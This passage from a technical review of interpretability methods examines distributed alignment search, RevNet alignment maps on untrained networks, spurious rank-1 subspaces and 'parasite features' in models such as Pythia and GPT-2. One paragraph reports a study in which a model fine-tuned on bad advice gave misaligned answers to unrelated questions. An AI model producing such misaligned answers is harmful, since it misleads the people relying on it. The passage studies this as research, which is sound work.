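| Samples with different equality relations | 0.16 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
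| Samples with different answers | 0.17 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.089 |

From the first layer to the third, the gap between different answers nearly quadruples, while the gap between different relations grows by only about a third. One would expect this if the network were turning the relations into an answer while keeping some information about them.

It is less clear whether the network uses nonlinearly encoded relations at the second layer. It could, because a nonlinear step still follows that layer. But a RevNet's success there is weak evidence that it does, since similar maps succeed on networks with random weights.

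### Networks with a planted algorithm

A second task is a better test, because Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm some of their networks used. The input has six objects in three pairs. The answer is "true" if the first and second pairs both match, or if the second and third pairs both match. An algorithm called And-Or-And computes these two conditions and joins them with "or". Another, called And-Or, checks whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the other pairs does, and answers "true" if both conditions hold. The two algorithms always give the same answer.

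They used interchange intervention training to plant one algorithm or the other in the second layer of a network, then froze the network and searched for both. The IIA at the second layer was:

| Planted algorithm | Linear map, planted algorithm | Linear map, rival | RevNet, either algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | nearly perfect | about 0.75 | nearly perfect |
| And-Or | nearly perfect | about 0.65 | perfect |

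Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, whereas RevNets fitted the wrong algorithm about as well as the right one. This is stronger evidence against unrestricted maps than their success on random weights, because here a trained network computes a known pair of variables and RevNets cannot identify that pair.

The experiment favours linear maps, though, because the training stored each variable in a fixed set of neurons, which is the simplest linear encoding. The result does not show that a linear search would recover an algorithm whose variables a network encoded nonlinearly.

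Limiting the size of a RevNet restores some of the contrast. On ordinary trained networks, single-layer RevNets reached near-perfect IIA for And-Or-And even with a hidden size of 4, but never did so for And-Or at the second layer at any hidden size. Some nonlinear maps can still distinguish between hypotheses, but the researcher has to know how large a map can be before it no longer does so.

### A variable that the maps could not fit

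Even the ten-layer RevNet failed to find an accurate alignment for one hypothesis on the equality task. This hypothesis has only one intermediate variable, the identity of the first object, and its IIA stayed near 50% for every type of map. Under the theorem, a perfect map exists if the assumptions hold, so Sutter and colleagues looked for the reason for the failure.

In each of ten runs, a check of 1.28 million random inputs found no two with the same hidden state. This suggests that the network had not lost the information and that the second assumption holds. The map had not simply failed to generalise from its training pairs, because its IIA on the 1.28 million training samples was also no higher than 55%. When the map was trained on only 1,000 samples, its training IIA rose above 99%.

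They conclude that the RevNet probably lacks the capacity for the complicated function in the proof. It can memorise the right outcome of 1,000 interventions, but not of 1.28 million. The 99% is therefore not evidence that the network uses the first object's identity as a variable, because a large map can reach high IIA on a small set of training pairs by memorising them.

The distances in the table above help explain why this variable is so hard. At the first layer, states with different equality relations are at least 0.011 apart, while the closest states overall are about a twentieth of that distance apart, so the map has to magnify very small differences to identify an object. The prediction also depends on whether the source's first object equals the base's second, so the swap has to produce a comparison between objects from two different runs. An equality relation is easier to transfer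 because it is a single yes-or-no value that the map can read from one state.

Practical maps are much weaker than the map in the proof. They can align a network with some variables it does not use, but not with every variable. So a failure with a RevNet can have the same causes as a failure with linear DAS, including too little capacity or training.

### Untrained language models

Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. After a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The high-level model has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other name. Copying this variable from a source text in which the giver is in the other position should make the model choose the giver's name instead.

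Sutter and colleagues intervened at the middle layer with k equal to half the width of the hidden state. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with RevNet maps, IIA was perfect on the randomly initialised versions of all four. It was lower on the trained versions of the two smallest. They suggest that late in training, the hidden states of these small models start to point in similar directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

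The task definition makes it easier to succeed on random weights because it counts only the two names as possible outputs. The map only has to produce a state from which the model scores "Juana" higher than "Kristi", not higher than every other word in its vocabulary.

As the model trained, simpler alignment maps became enough to reach high IIA. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet had nearly perfect IIA at every checkpoint, including the one before any training. A four-layer RevNet was similar, apart from a dip at step 1,000. One- and two-layer RevNets reached perfect IIA only later in training. Linear maps came close to it only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task.

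This last pattern suggests that the trained model encodes the variable linearly. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also found that the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. When the subspace spans half the dimensions of a 1,024-dimensional state, the map has about 262,000 free parameters that can be fitted to the task.

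When the map was trained on the random 31-million-parameter model, its loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps and then fell suddenly. The experiment used two passes over a million training interventions, in batches of 256, or about 3,900 steps per pass. After one pass, the map would have seemed to fail, and the random model would have looked like a successful control. Researchers therefore need to train the map on the random network for at least as long as on the trained one, and preferably longer.

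Results also varied between five copies of the 410-million-parameter model that started from different random weights. One never learned the task. Another learned it, but the RevNet search failed to find an alignment, probably because of poor optimisation.

### Names the map has never seen

In the main Pythia experiment, the training and test data could share names but not sentences. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on the largest model with no names shared between the two sets. On random weights, even the RevNet now failed. On the trained model, the RevNet still had perfect IIA, and the linear map's was reasonably high.

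A plausible explanation is that random later layers process each name differently. To make such a model choose "Kristi" over "Juana", the map has to learn which changes to the hidden state favour "Kristi", and this does not help it find the changes that favour "Ahmed". A trained model has a general mechanism for copying a name from the text, so changing the variable that controls this mechanism works for any name, including new ones.

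This is the paper's clearest separation between learned and accidental alignments, but it covers only one task and one layer of one model. It also does not generalise to every variable. In the equality task, every object is a random vector, so the test objects were already new, yet the RevNet still exceeded 80% accuracy on random weights.

The difference probably lies in what the map has to learn. The first layer of the equality network multiplies a 16-dimensional input by a random 16 × 16 matrix, which is almost certainly invertible, so the hidden state retains the whole input. The map can learn a general rule for whether two vectors match, and it only has to output "true" or "false". Both the rule and the possible outputs stay the same for new objects. Testing on held-out entities therefore detects a map that has memorised entities, but it can miss one that has learned to compute the variable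 itself.

A real variable can also fail this test. If a model represents rare names differently from common ones, a subspace trained on common names may not transfer. The failure would then limit the hypothesis to common names without showing that the alignment was accidental.

### Gaps in the other controls

Randomly initialised networks are the most direct control for what a search can achieve without a learned algorithm. The comparison is fair only if the rank, map, number of pairs and training time are the same for both networks. Even then, the untrained score is not a reliable floor for trained networks, because training changes how easily a map can access the information. The small Pythia models, for example, were harder to align after training. Training can also create structure a search can use that random weights lack, including spurious pathways through which even a linear subspace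 can change the output. Early checkpoints are a useful additional control because they have some of this structure but cannot yet solve the task.

Control tasks keep the trained weights and change the labels instead. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed them for probes in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label and measured how well a probe could learn it. A probe that learns arbitrary labels as easily as real ones is probably memorising. Sutter and colleagues note that the 2024 benchmark CausalGym applied the method to interventions. There, a swap might have to make the model predict "dog" instead of "give" where grammar offers no reason for either.

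Arbitrary labels measure memorisation, but a map can succeed on random weights without memorising. The equality experiments suggest how this could happen. RevNets can swap the equality relations on random weights because matching follows a rule that a map can learn. The ten-layer RevNet could not fit 1.28 million samples for the first-object hypothesis, so it would probably also fail on that many arbitrary labels. From that failure, a researcher might wrongly conclude that its success on the equality relations was genuine. A control task with a regular but irrelevant rule would be harder to pass by accident. For example, researchers could train the map to swap whether the first object is longer than the second, which the equality task never requires.

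Swapping a random subspace of the same rank as the learned one shows the effect of a swap without any search. A random subspace W of rank k captures on average only k/d of the squared norm of a d-dimensional vector, so a learned subspace along directions where the inputs differ strongly can make a far larger change at the same rank. For example, if a learned subspace captures 10% of the squared difference between two 4,096-dimensional states, a random subspace needs a rank of about 410 to capture as much.

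*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* acknowledges this limitation in a related experiment. After a model was fine-tuned on bad advice, 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing a previously extracted subspace from the model's hidden states throughout fine-tuning reduced this to 0%, while removing a random subspace of equal rank left it at 27.5%. The paper notes that the random subspace matched the extracted one in rank but not in the share of the hidden state it carried. The paper's subspaces for individual topics have rank 4 in a 5,120-dimensional state, and a random subspace of that rank carries only about 0.08% of the squared norm. Removing so little would probably have no effect even if the behaviour had nothing to do with the extracted subspace.

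Drawing random directions from the leading principal components would match the size of the change more closely. Researchers also need many draws, because results can vary widely between them. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, adding a random direction to the hidden state changed the answer in 2% to 57% of trials, depending on the draw. A direction built by hand changed the answer in 48% of trials, which is well above the lowest draw but within the range of 16% to 58% that 20 random directions produced.

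Even a well-matched random subspace does not control for the effect of training the alignment map. A trained RevNet reaches 100% interchange intervention accuracy on an untrained Pythia model, so it would presumably beat a random subspace there by a wide margin. Beating a random subspace therefore shows that training the map had an effect, but does not show that the network learned the variable.

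The last option is to plot IIA against the complexity of the map, as in the Pythia experiment, and look for a simple map that works only after the network has learned the task. However, nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers who work on probes debated the same trade-off for years without settling it. Calling a map "linear" doesn't resolve the problem, since linear DAS also gained accuracy on very wide random networks. A slow search can also distort the curve by making a map look too weak when it only needed more training.

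### Replies to the theorem

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* responds directly to the theorem. It argues that its alignments are not just flexible fits, because its maps are linear, it reports results relative to random subspaces, and its subspaces make predictions that a mere fit would not. The checks it lists do not include a randomly initialised network.

Its main prediction is that a rank-8 subspace trained on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical situation, will work unchanged on others, such as beliefs or past events. The paper scores this transfer from 0, for a random subspace, to 1, for a subspace tested on the kind of context it was trained on. The scores were 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B, all above the threshold of 0.7 set in advance. The transferred subspaces changed about 80 to 90% of answers, compared with 28 to 38% for random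 subspaces of the same rank.

Testing whether an alignment transfers across contexts is harder to pass than testing it on new examples of the same kind, and a lookup table would probably fail. But all the contexts use the same four colours as answers, so a subspace that only carried the colour the model was about to output would transfer too. This is a greater concern for Qwen, where the swap takes place at layer 34 of 36, than for Pythia (layer 19 of 32) or Falcon3 (layer 13 of 22).

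The paper's other prediction is weaker evidence. The prompt gave Qwen a rule that assigns blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Intervening on a subspace trained to change the reported colour always changed the colour but never the person. Intervening on one trained to change the person always changed the person, and also changed the reported colour in 32% of trials. The paper takes this as a sign that the model uses separate subspaces to report a value and to reason with it. The same result could arise if each search had found a direction that favours its own answer words. If the first subspace held the colour the rule depends on, changing it should have changed the person as well.

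The theorem also revives an old problem in the philosophy of computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard recount early proposals that a physical system implements an algorithm if some mapping makes its states follow the algorithm's steps. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was too permissive, because such a mapping is easy to find. One response was to require the mapping to preserve causal relationships, which is also the idea behind interchange interventions.

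The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough if any invertible map is allowed. The experiment with new names supports Geiger, Harding and Icard's proposal to judge a map by its predictions for new inputs, because only this test distinguished the RevNet's success on the trained model from its success on the random one.

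## Linear subspaces that work through spurious pathways

A flexible nonlinear alignment map can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. A rank-1 linear swap can also mislead, even in a trained network that solves the task, because it may rely on later layers that respond to a particular direction only after training. A control on a randomly initialised network can miss this problem, since the same search can fail there even when the subspace found in the trained network does not isolate a variable the network uses.

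### Two directions that only work together

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that has one input x, three hidden neurons and one output:

`h = (x, 0, x)`

`y = 2·h2 + h3`

The output always equals the input x, which reaches the output through h3. The neuron h1 also varies with x, but it is disconnected, meaning nothing later depends on it. The neuron h2 would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is dormant because it is 0 on every input.

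Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We swap along the direction halfway between h1 and h2, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The difference between the states is (4, 0, 4), and its component along this direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding that component to the base state gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the swap had copied x.

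| What the researcher copies | State after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The direction halfway between h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Both h1 and h2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along the halfway direction takes the difference in h1 between the two runs and adds half of it to h2. Patching the whole plane of h1 and h2 doesn't do this, because each neuron then gets its own value from the source run. A rank-1 subspace can therefore succeed where a rank-2 subspace that contains it fails.

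DAS tends to find such directions because its loss rewards them. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let g be the gradient of the log odds of the source's answer. To first order, a swap along a unit vector w changes the log odds by (w·Δ)(w·g). The largest possible value is

`½ (|Δ||g| + Δ·g)`

and the direction that bisects the angle between Δ and g achieves it. A full swap changes the log odds by only Δ·g. If Δ and g are at right angles, the full swap does nothing, but the best single direction still has an effect of ½|Δ||g|.

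The film-review direction that Tanyel and Ayvaz found in Qwen moved the log odds three times as far as the full swap. By this formula, the cosine of the angle between Δ and g is at most 0.2 for a typical pair. Most of the difference between the states at that site therefore had no effect on the answer, though this alone does not make the direction spurious.

### An unexpected success in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, the task in the Pythia experiments. A typical prompt is "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", with the answer "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information to the last token about whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to pick the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between the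 two groups but contributes almost nothing to the task, so a search for the name position there should fail.

They ran DAS at rank 1 on the 3,072 neurons of this feed-forward part and, for comparison, on the residual stream after layer 8. Base and source differed only in the order of the two names, and the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates. Besides IIA, they measured the percentage by which a swap reduced the log odds of the correct name over the other name. At 100%, the two names are equally likely, and above that the wrong name is more likely.

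They also split each learned direction into a connected and a disconnected part. This is easy for the feed-forward neurons because the next matrix maps their 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. In the residual stream, every direction affects at least one later component, so they counted only the 192 dimensions that three of the later heads read as connected.

| What the researcher copies | Fall in log odds | IIA |
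|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the feed-forward neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Full residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the feed-forward neurons, swapping one direction removes nearly half of the model's preference for the correct name, while swapping all the neurons slightly strengthens that preference. To first order, swapping the other 3,071 dimensions must therefore strengthen the preference by about 55 points. As in the toy network, the feed-forward direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, whereas the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect.

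The problem persisted at higher rank. A 100-dimensional feed-forward subspace reduced the log odds by 62% and had an IIA of 13%. Makelov and colleagues then split each of the 100 directions into its two parts and copied the 200-dimensional subspace that the parts span. The reduction dropped to 17% and IIA to 2%. The same procedure in the residual stream left IIA almost unchanged, at 86% compared with 89% before the split.

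Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction on a feed-forward layer with random weights and added the change it produced to the output of the real layer. This reduced the log odds even more than the original direction did. The result depends on the layer's position in the network, not on what the layer has learned. They expect similar directions in most feed-forward layers that lie between two communicating components, because such a layer's activations will usually differ between the two cases and its output matrix can write in any direction of the residual stream.

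The same facts would also fit a layer with two subspaces that both carry the name position but whose effects cancel in ordinary runs. In the toy network, a swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4 and a swap along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. Makelov and colleagues accept that their data allow this, but think it unlikely that strong features cancel so exactly in so many layers. The result with random weights supports their view, because training could not have put two opposing copies in that layer.

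### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments*, object to calling these cases illusions. They apply the component test to h3, the accepted right answer in the toy network. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the connected part alone, the swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect, so by this test the intuitive explanation would be an illusion too.

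The size of the loss depends on whether the test rescales the connected part, which has a length of 0.45. The swap formula uses the direction twice, so without rescaling the effect shrinks to 0.45², or 20%. Makelov and colleagues swap the subspace that the connected part spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length one, and the output is then 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes the loss in this network, whereas Wu and colleagues expect it to increase the loss.

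That does not fix the test in the toy network, because the spurious direction also passes it after rescaling. The network has a single linear output, so the connected part of any direction that has one is a multiple of (0, 2, 1). Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the hidden layer lets the spurious direction take over the role of h3. They consider the distinction meaningful in a real network because the rotation would have to mix components with different functions, such as attention heads and feed-forward layers.

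The reply's more general argument is harder to dismiss. Inputs make hidden states vary in many directions, and ordinary training does not remove the variation that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part. A large loss in the component test is therefore a reason to suspect that a direction works through a spurious pathway, but it does not prove that it does.

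Wu and colleagues also regard an IIA of 4% as a failure to find anything. Their own search gave 4% in the feed-forward neurons of layer 8 and 70% in the residual stream. They warn that a percentage fall in log odds can exaggerate an effect, since a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a fall of about 50%. In this experiment, though, the average log odds were about 3.3, so a 47% fall reduces the odds from roughly 27 to 1 to 6 to 1.

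A low IIA at a single component is also weak evidence that the component plays no part. When Wu and colleagues searched each attention head of layer 8 separately, IIA was 0% for every head, including two that earlier work had identified as sources of the name position.

Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each of 40 pairs of facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested it on the same pair. Training can then produce a direction that only elicits one answer. The experiment with names avoids this weakness because it used new test sentences.

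Both sides agree that such directions are common in feed-forward layers and that the residual stream of layer 8 holds the name position. They disagree about what successful control explains. Wu and colleagues think it reveals a real fact about the network's causal structure, whereas Makelov and colleagues want an explanation of what the network does in ordinary runs. There is no accepted definition of the true mechanism that would settle this. The full swap is the more relevant evidence on whether GPT-2 normally passes the name position through this feed-forward layer, and it shows no such signal passing in the expected direction.

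### Parasite features

Makelov and colleagues describe directions that combine a disconnected part with a dormant one. *Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, describes a broader class in which both parts may belong to variables that the network uses. One part is a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some property, and the other is a steering direction, which changes the output. An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it links two such directions that the network processes independently.

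Their main example links the subject's gender to the verb's number. The hypothesis is that a model continues "The man next to the counter" with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". No competent language model follows this rule, so any swap that appears to confirm it must be spurious.

A state with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Let g be −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, let n be −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and let the network output "are" if n is positive. The base "the man" has the state (−1, −1), and the source "the woman" has (1, −1). Suppose the alignment map takes each state to (g, n − g). Copying g from the source and keeping the base's n − g, which is 0, gives g = 1 and n = 1, so the network outputs "are". The map is linear and invertible, and the swap copies only one number.

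A rank-1 swap with a rotation map fails here. Such a swap has to write along the same direction from which it reads, so it can add at most half of the difference in g to n. That moves n from −1 to 0, just short of a plural. If the genders were at −3 and 3 instead, n would reach 2 and the swap would work. A general linear map can read along one vector r and write along another vector w:

`h′ = h_base + (r·(h_source − h_base)) w, where r·w = 1`

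Since w can be long, the map can amplify a small difference. Sutter and colleagues prove that both kinds of map can find parasite features, under different conditions. For general linear maps, the two directions must not be parallel, and the states within each class must be close enough that amplifying their differences does not change the output. For rotations, the classes must also be far apart. Each class must lie further from the midpoint along the discriminative direction than the sum of the steering threshold and the largest value of any state along the steering direction.

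Their experiments used a map that rotates the state, applies a general linear map to only two of the coordinates, and copies one of them. In Pythia-1b, this map linked gender to verb number more strongly than a rotation did. They repeated the test on two other models, with the effect measured as a change in log odds:

| Model | Rotation, best layer | Rotation and linear map, best layer |
|---|---|---|
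| GPT-2 medium | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 2.83 |

A value of 2.53 means the swap multiplied the odds by about 12. The real number-agreement task in Pythia-1b reached 4.3. Sutter and colleagues leave open why the two maps did equally well in GPT-2 medium, but one possible reason is that ordinary rank-1 DAS found a parasite feature in that model.

The practical risk is greater with a plausible variable, since nobody would propose a rule linking gender to verb number. Mueller and colleagues had looked for a carry variable in two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, with limited success. But the slightly more flexible map found an alignment at layer 20, where swapping the carry changed the sum by 10, as predicted.

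Sutter and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to change the sum by a number other than 10 when the carry changed. Accuracy was at least 96.6% for every number from 1 to 9. Addition never requires a carry to change the sum by 3, for example, so these alignments must be spurious, and the success with 10 is no better evidence for a carry than the success with 3.

Deleting the two dimensions that the map used also hardly affected ordinary addition. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% after deleting random pairs of dimensions. This result alone is not conclusive, because backup components could hide a larger effect. None of these findings rules out that the model encodes the carry in another way.

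### States outside the normal range

A swap that activates a dormant direction produces a state that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that ordinary swaps often do too. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. For three common methods, including Boundless DAS on the price task, they also found that the distance between natural and altered states was greater than the distance between two samples of natural states.

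Moving a state outside its normal range is often harmless. If later layers ignore the unusual part of the state, or use only the sign of a coordinate, the computation stays the same. The move becomes a problem when the new state activates a hidden pathway. In one worked example, two neurons signal class A in ordinary runs. Adding the average difference between the classes to a state from class B leaves both neurons inactive but activates a third that no natural input activates, and the network outputs A.

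In an extended version of this network, the same change gives the answer A in some contexts and C in others, where an ordinary run would not give C. A test that covers only the contexts that give A would miss this.

To keep altered states closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the DAS loss. The penalty compares the altered state with the average of natural states that have the values the swap should produce. On the price task, a small penalty reduced the distance from natural states without lowering IIA. On artificial data with ten classes, training with only a version of the penalty reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 0.99. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

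*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that distance from natural states rises for harmless and harmful changes alike. This distance can also miss a parasite feature. In the gender example, the swap turned "the man" into the state (1, 1), which is the natural state for "the women", so comparing it with all natural states would reveal nothing. A comparison with "the woman", at (1, −1), would show that the swap also changed the subject's number.

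General similarity measures can be too coarse to show whether an intervention has activated a dormant direction. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altered states in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the original states and stayed within the natural range. But a cosine of 0.99 still allows a perpendicular change about 14% as long as the original state, which could be enough to activate a dormant direction.

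In the study, swapping the state at one token restored 24.3% of the effect on the model's stated confidence, while a similar swap at the next token, the control position, restored none. General disruption is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a spurious pathway specific to the first of these two tokens would give the same result.

### Testing a subspace that works

The most direct test of a successful subspace is to copy its parts separately and then together. In the gender example, the map reads g and changes n, so the researcher would copy the whole plane of g and n. The base then becomes (1, −1), the state for "the woman", and the network still outputs "is". If a variable lay in this plane, copying the plane on minimal pairs should transfer it.

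In a related check, Sutter and colleagues moved prompts to many points in the plane their map had found and recorded how the output changed. For the parasite features, the natural states of both classes lay in a region where the output did not change. For genuine number agreement, the natural states of each class lay in the region that produces that class's output.

Swapping the full component on minimal pairs tests all its dimensions together. If the full swap fails where swapping a small subspace succeeds, the researcher needs to explain what normally cancels the subspace's effect. A successful full swap is less informative, because the variable may be at the site but in a different subspace from the one tested. In the first toy network, copying all three neurons works, but so does copying only the spurious direction.

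Another useful check is whether the network writes to the learned direction and reads from it in ordinary runs. In the residual stream of GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues calculated the direction that most affects how the later heads attend to the two names. Its cosine similarity to the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Of the earlier components, only the heads already known to supply the name position wrote different values to the DAS direction for the two name orders. This evidence does not depend on whether the swap succeeds, but it requires some prior knowledge of the components involved.

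Testing on new examples of the same task does not rule out a spurious pathway. Sutter and colleagues trained a map to link a review's topic (entertainment or food) to whether Llama called its sentiment positive or negative. On nouns and adjectives absent from training, swaps between topics still multiplied the odds of the target answer by about 37. A parasite feature can generalise well because both directions it links are general.

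Transfer to a different task is a stricter test. Grant and colleagues trained alignments on one group of classes in their artificial data and tested them on another group that used the same two variables. Alignments that had pushed states further from the natural range did worse on the new group, and this distance explained 73% of the variation in their accuracy. But a parasite feature can still pass this test if the new task uses the same two directions. For example, the link between gender and verb number could work in many kinds of sentence without being part of how the model chooses a verb.
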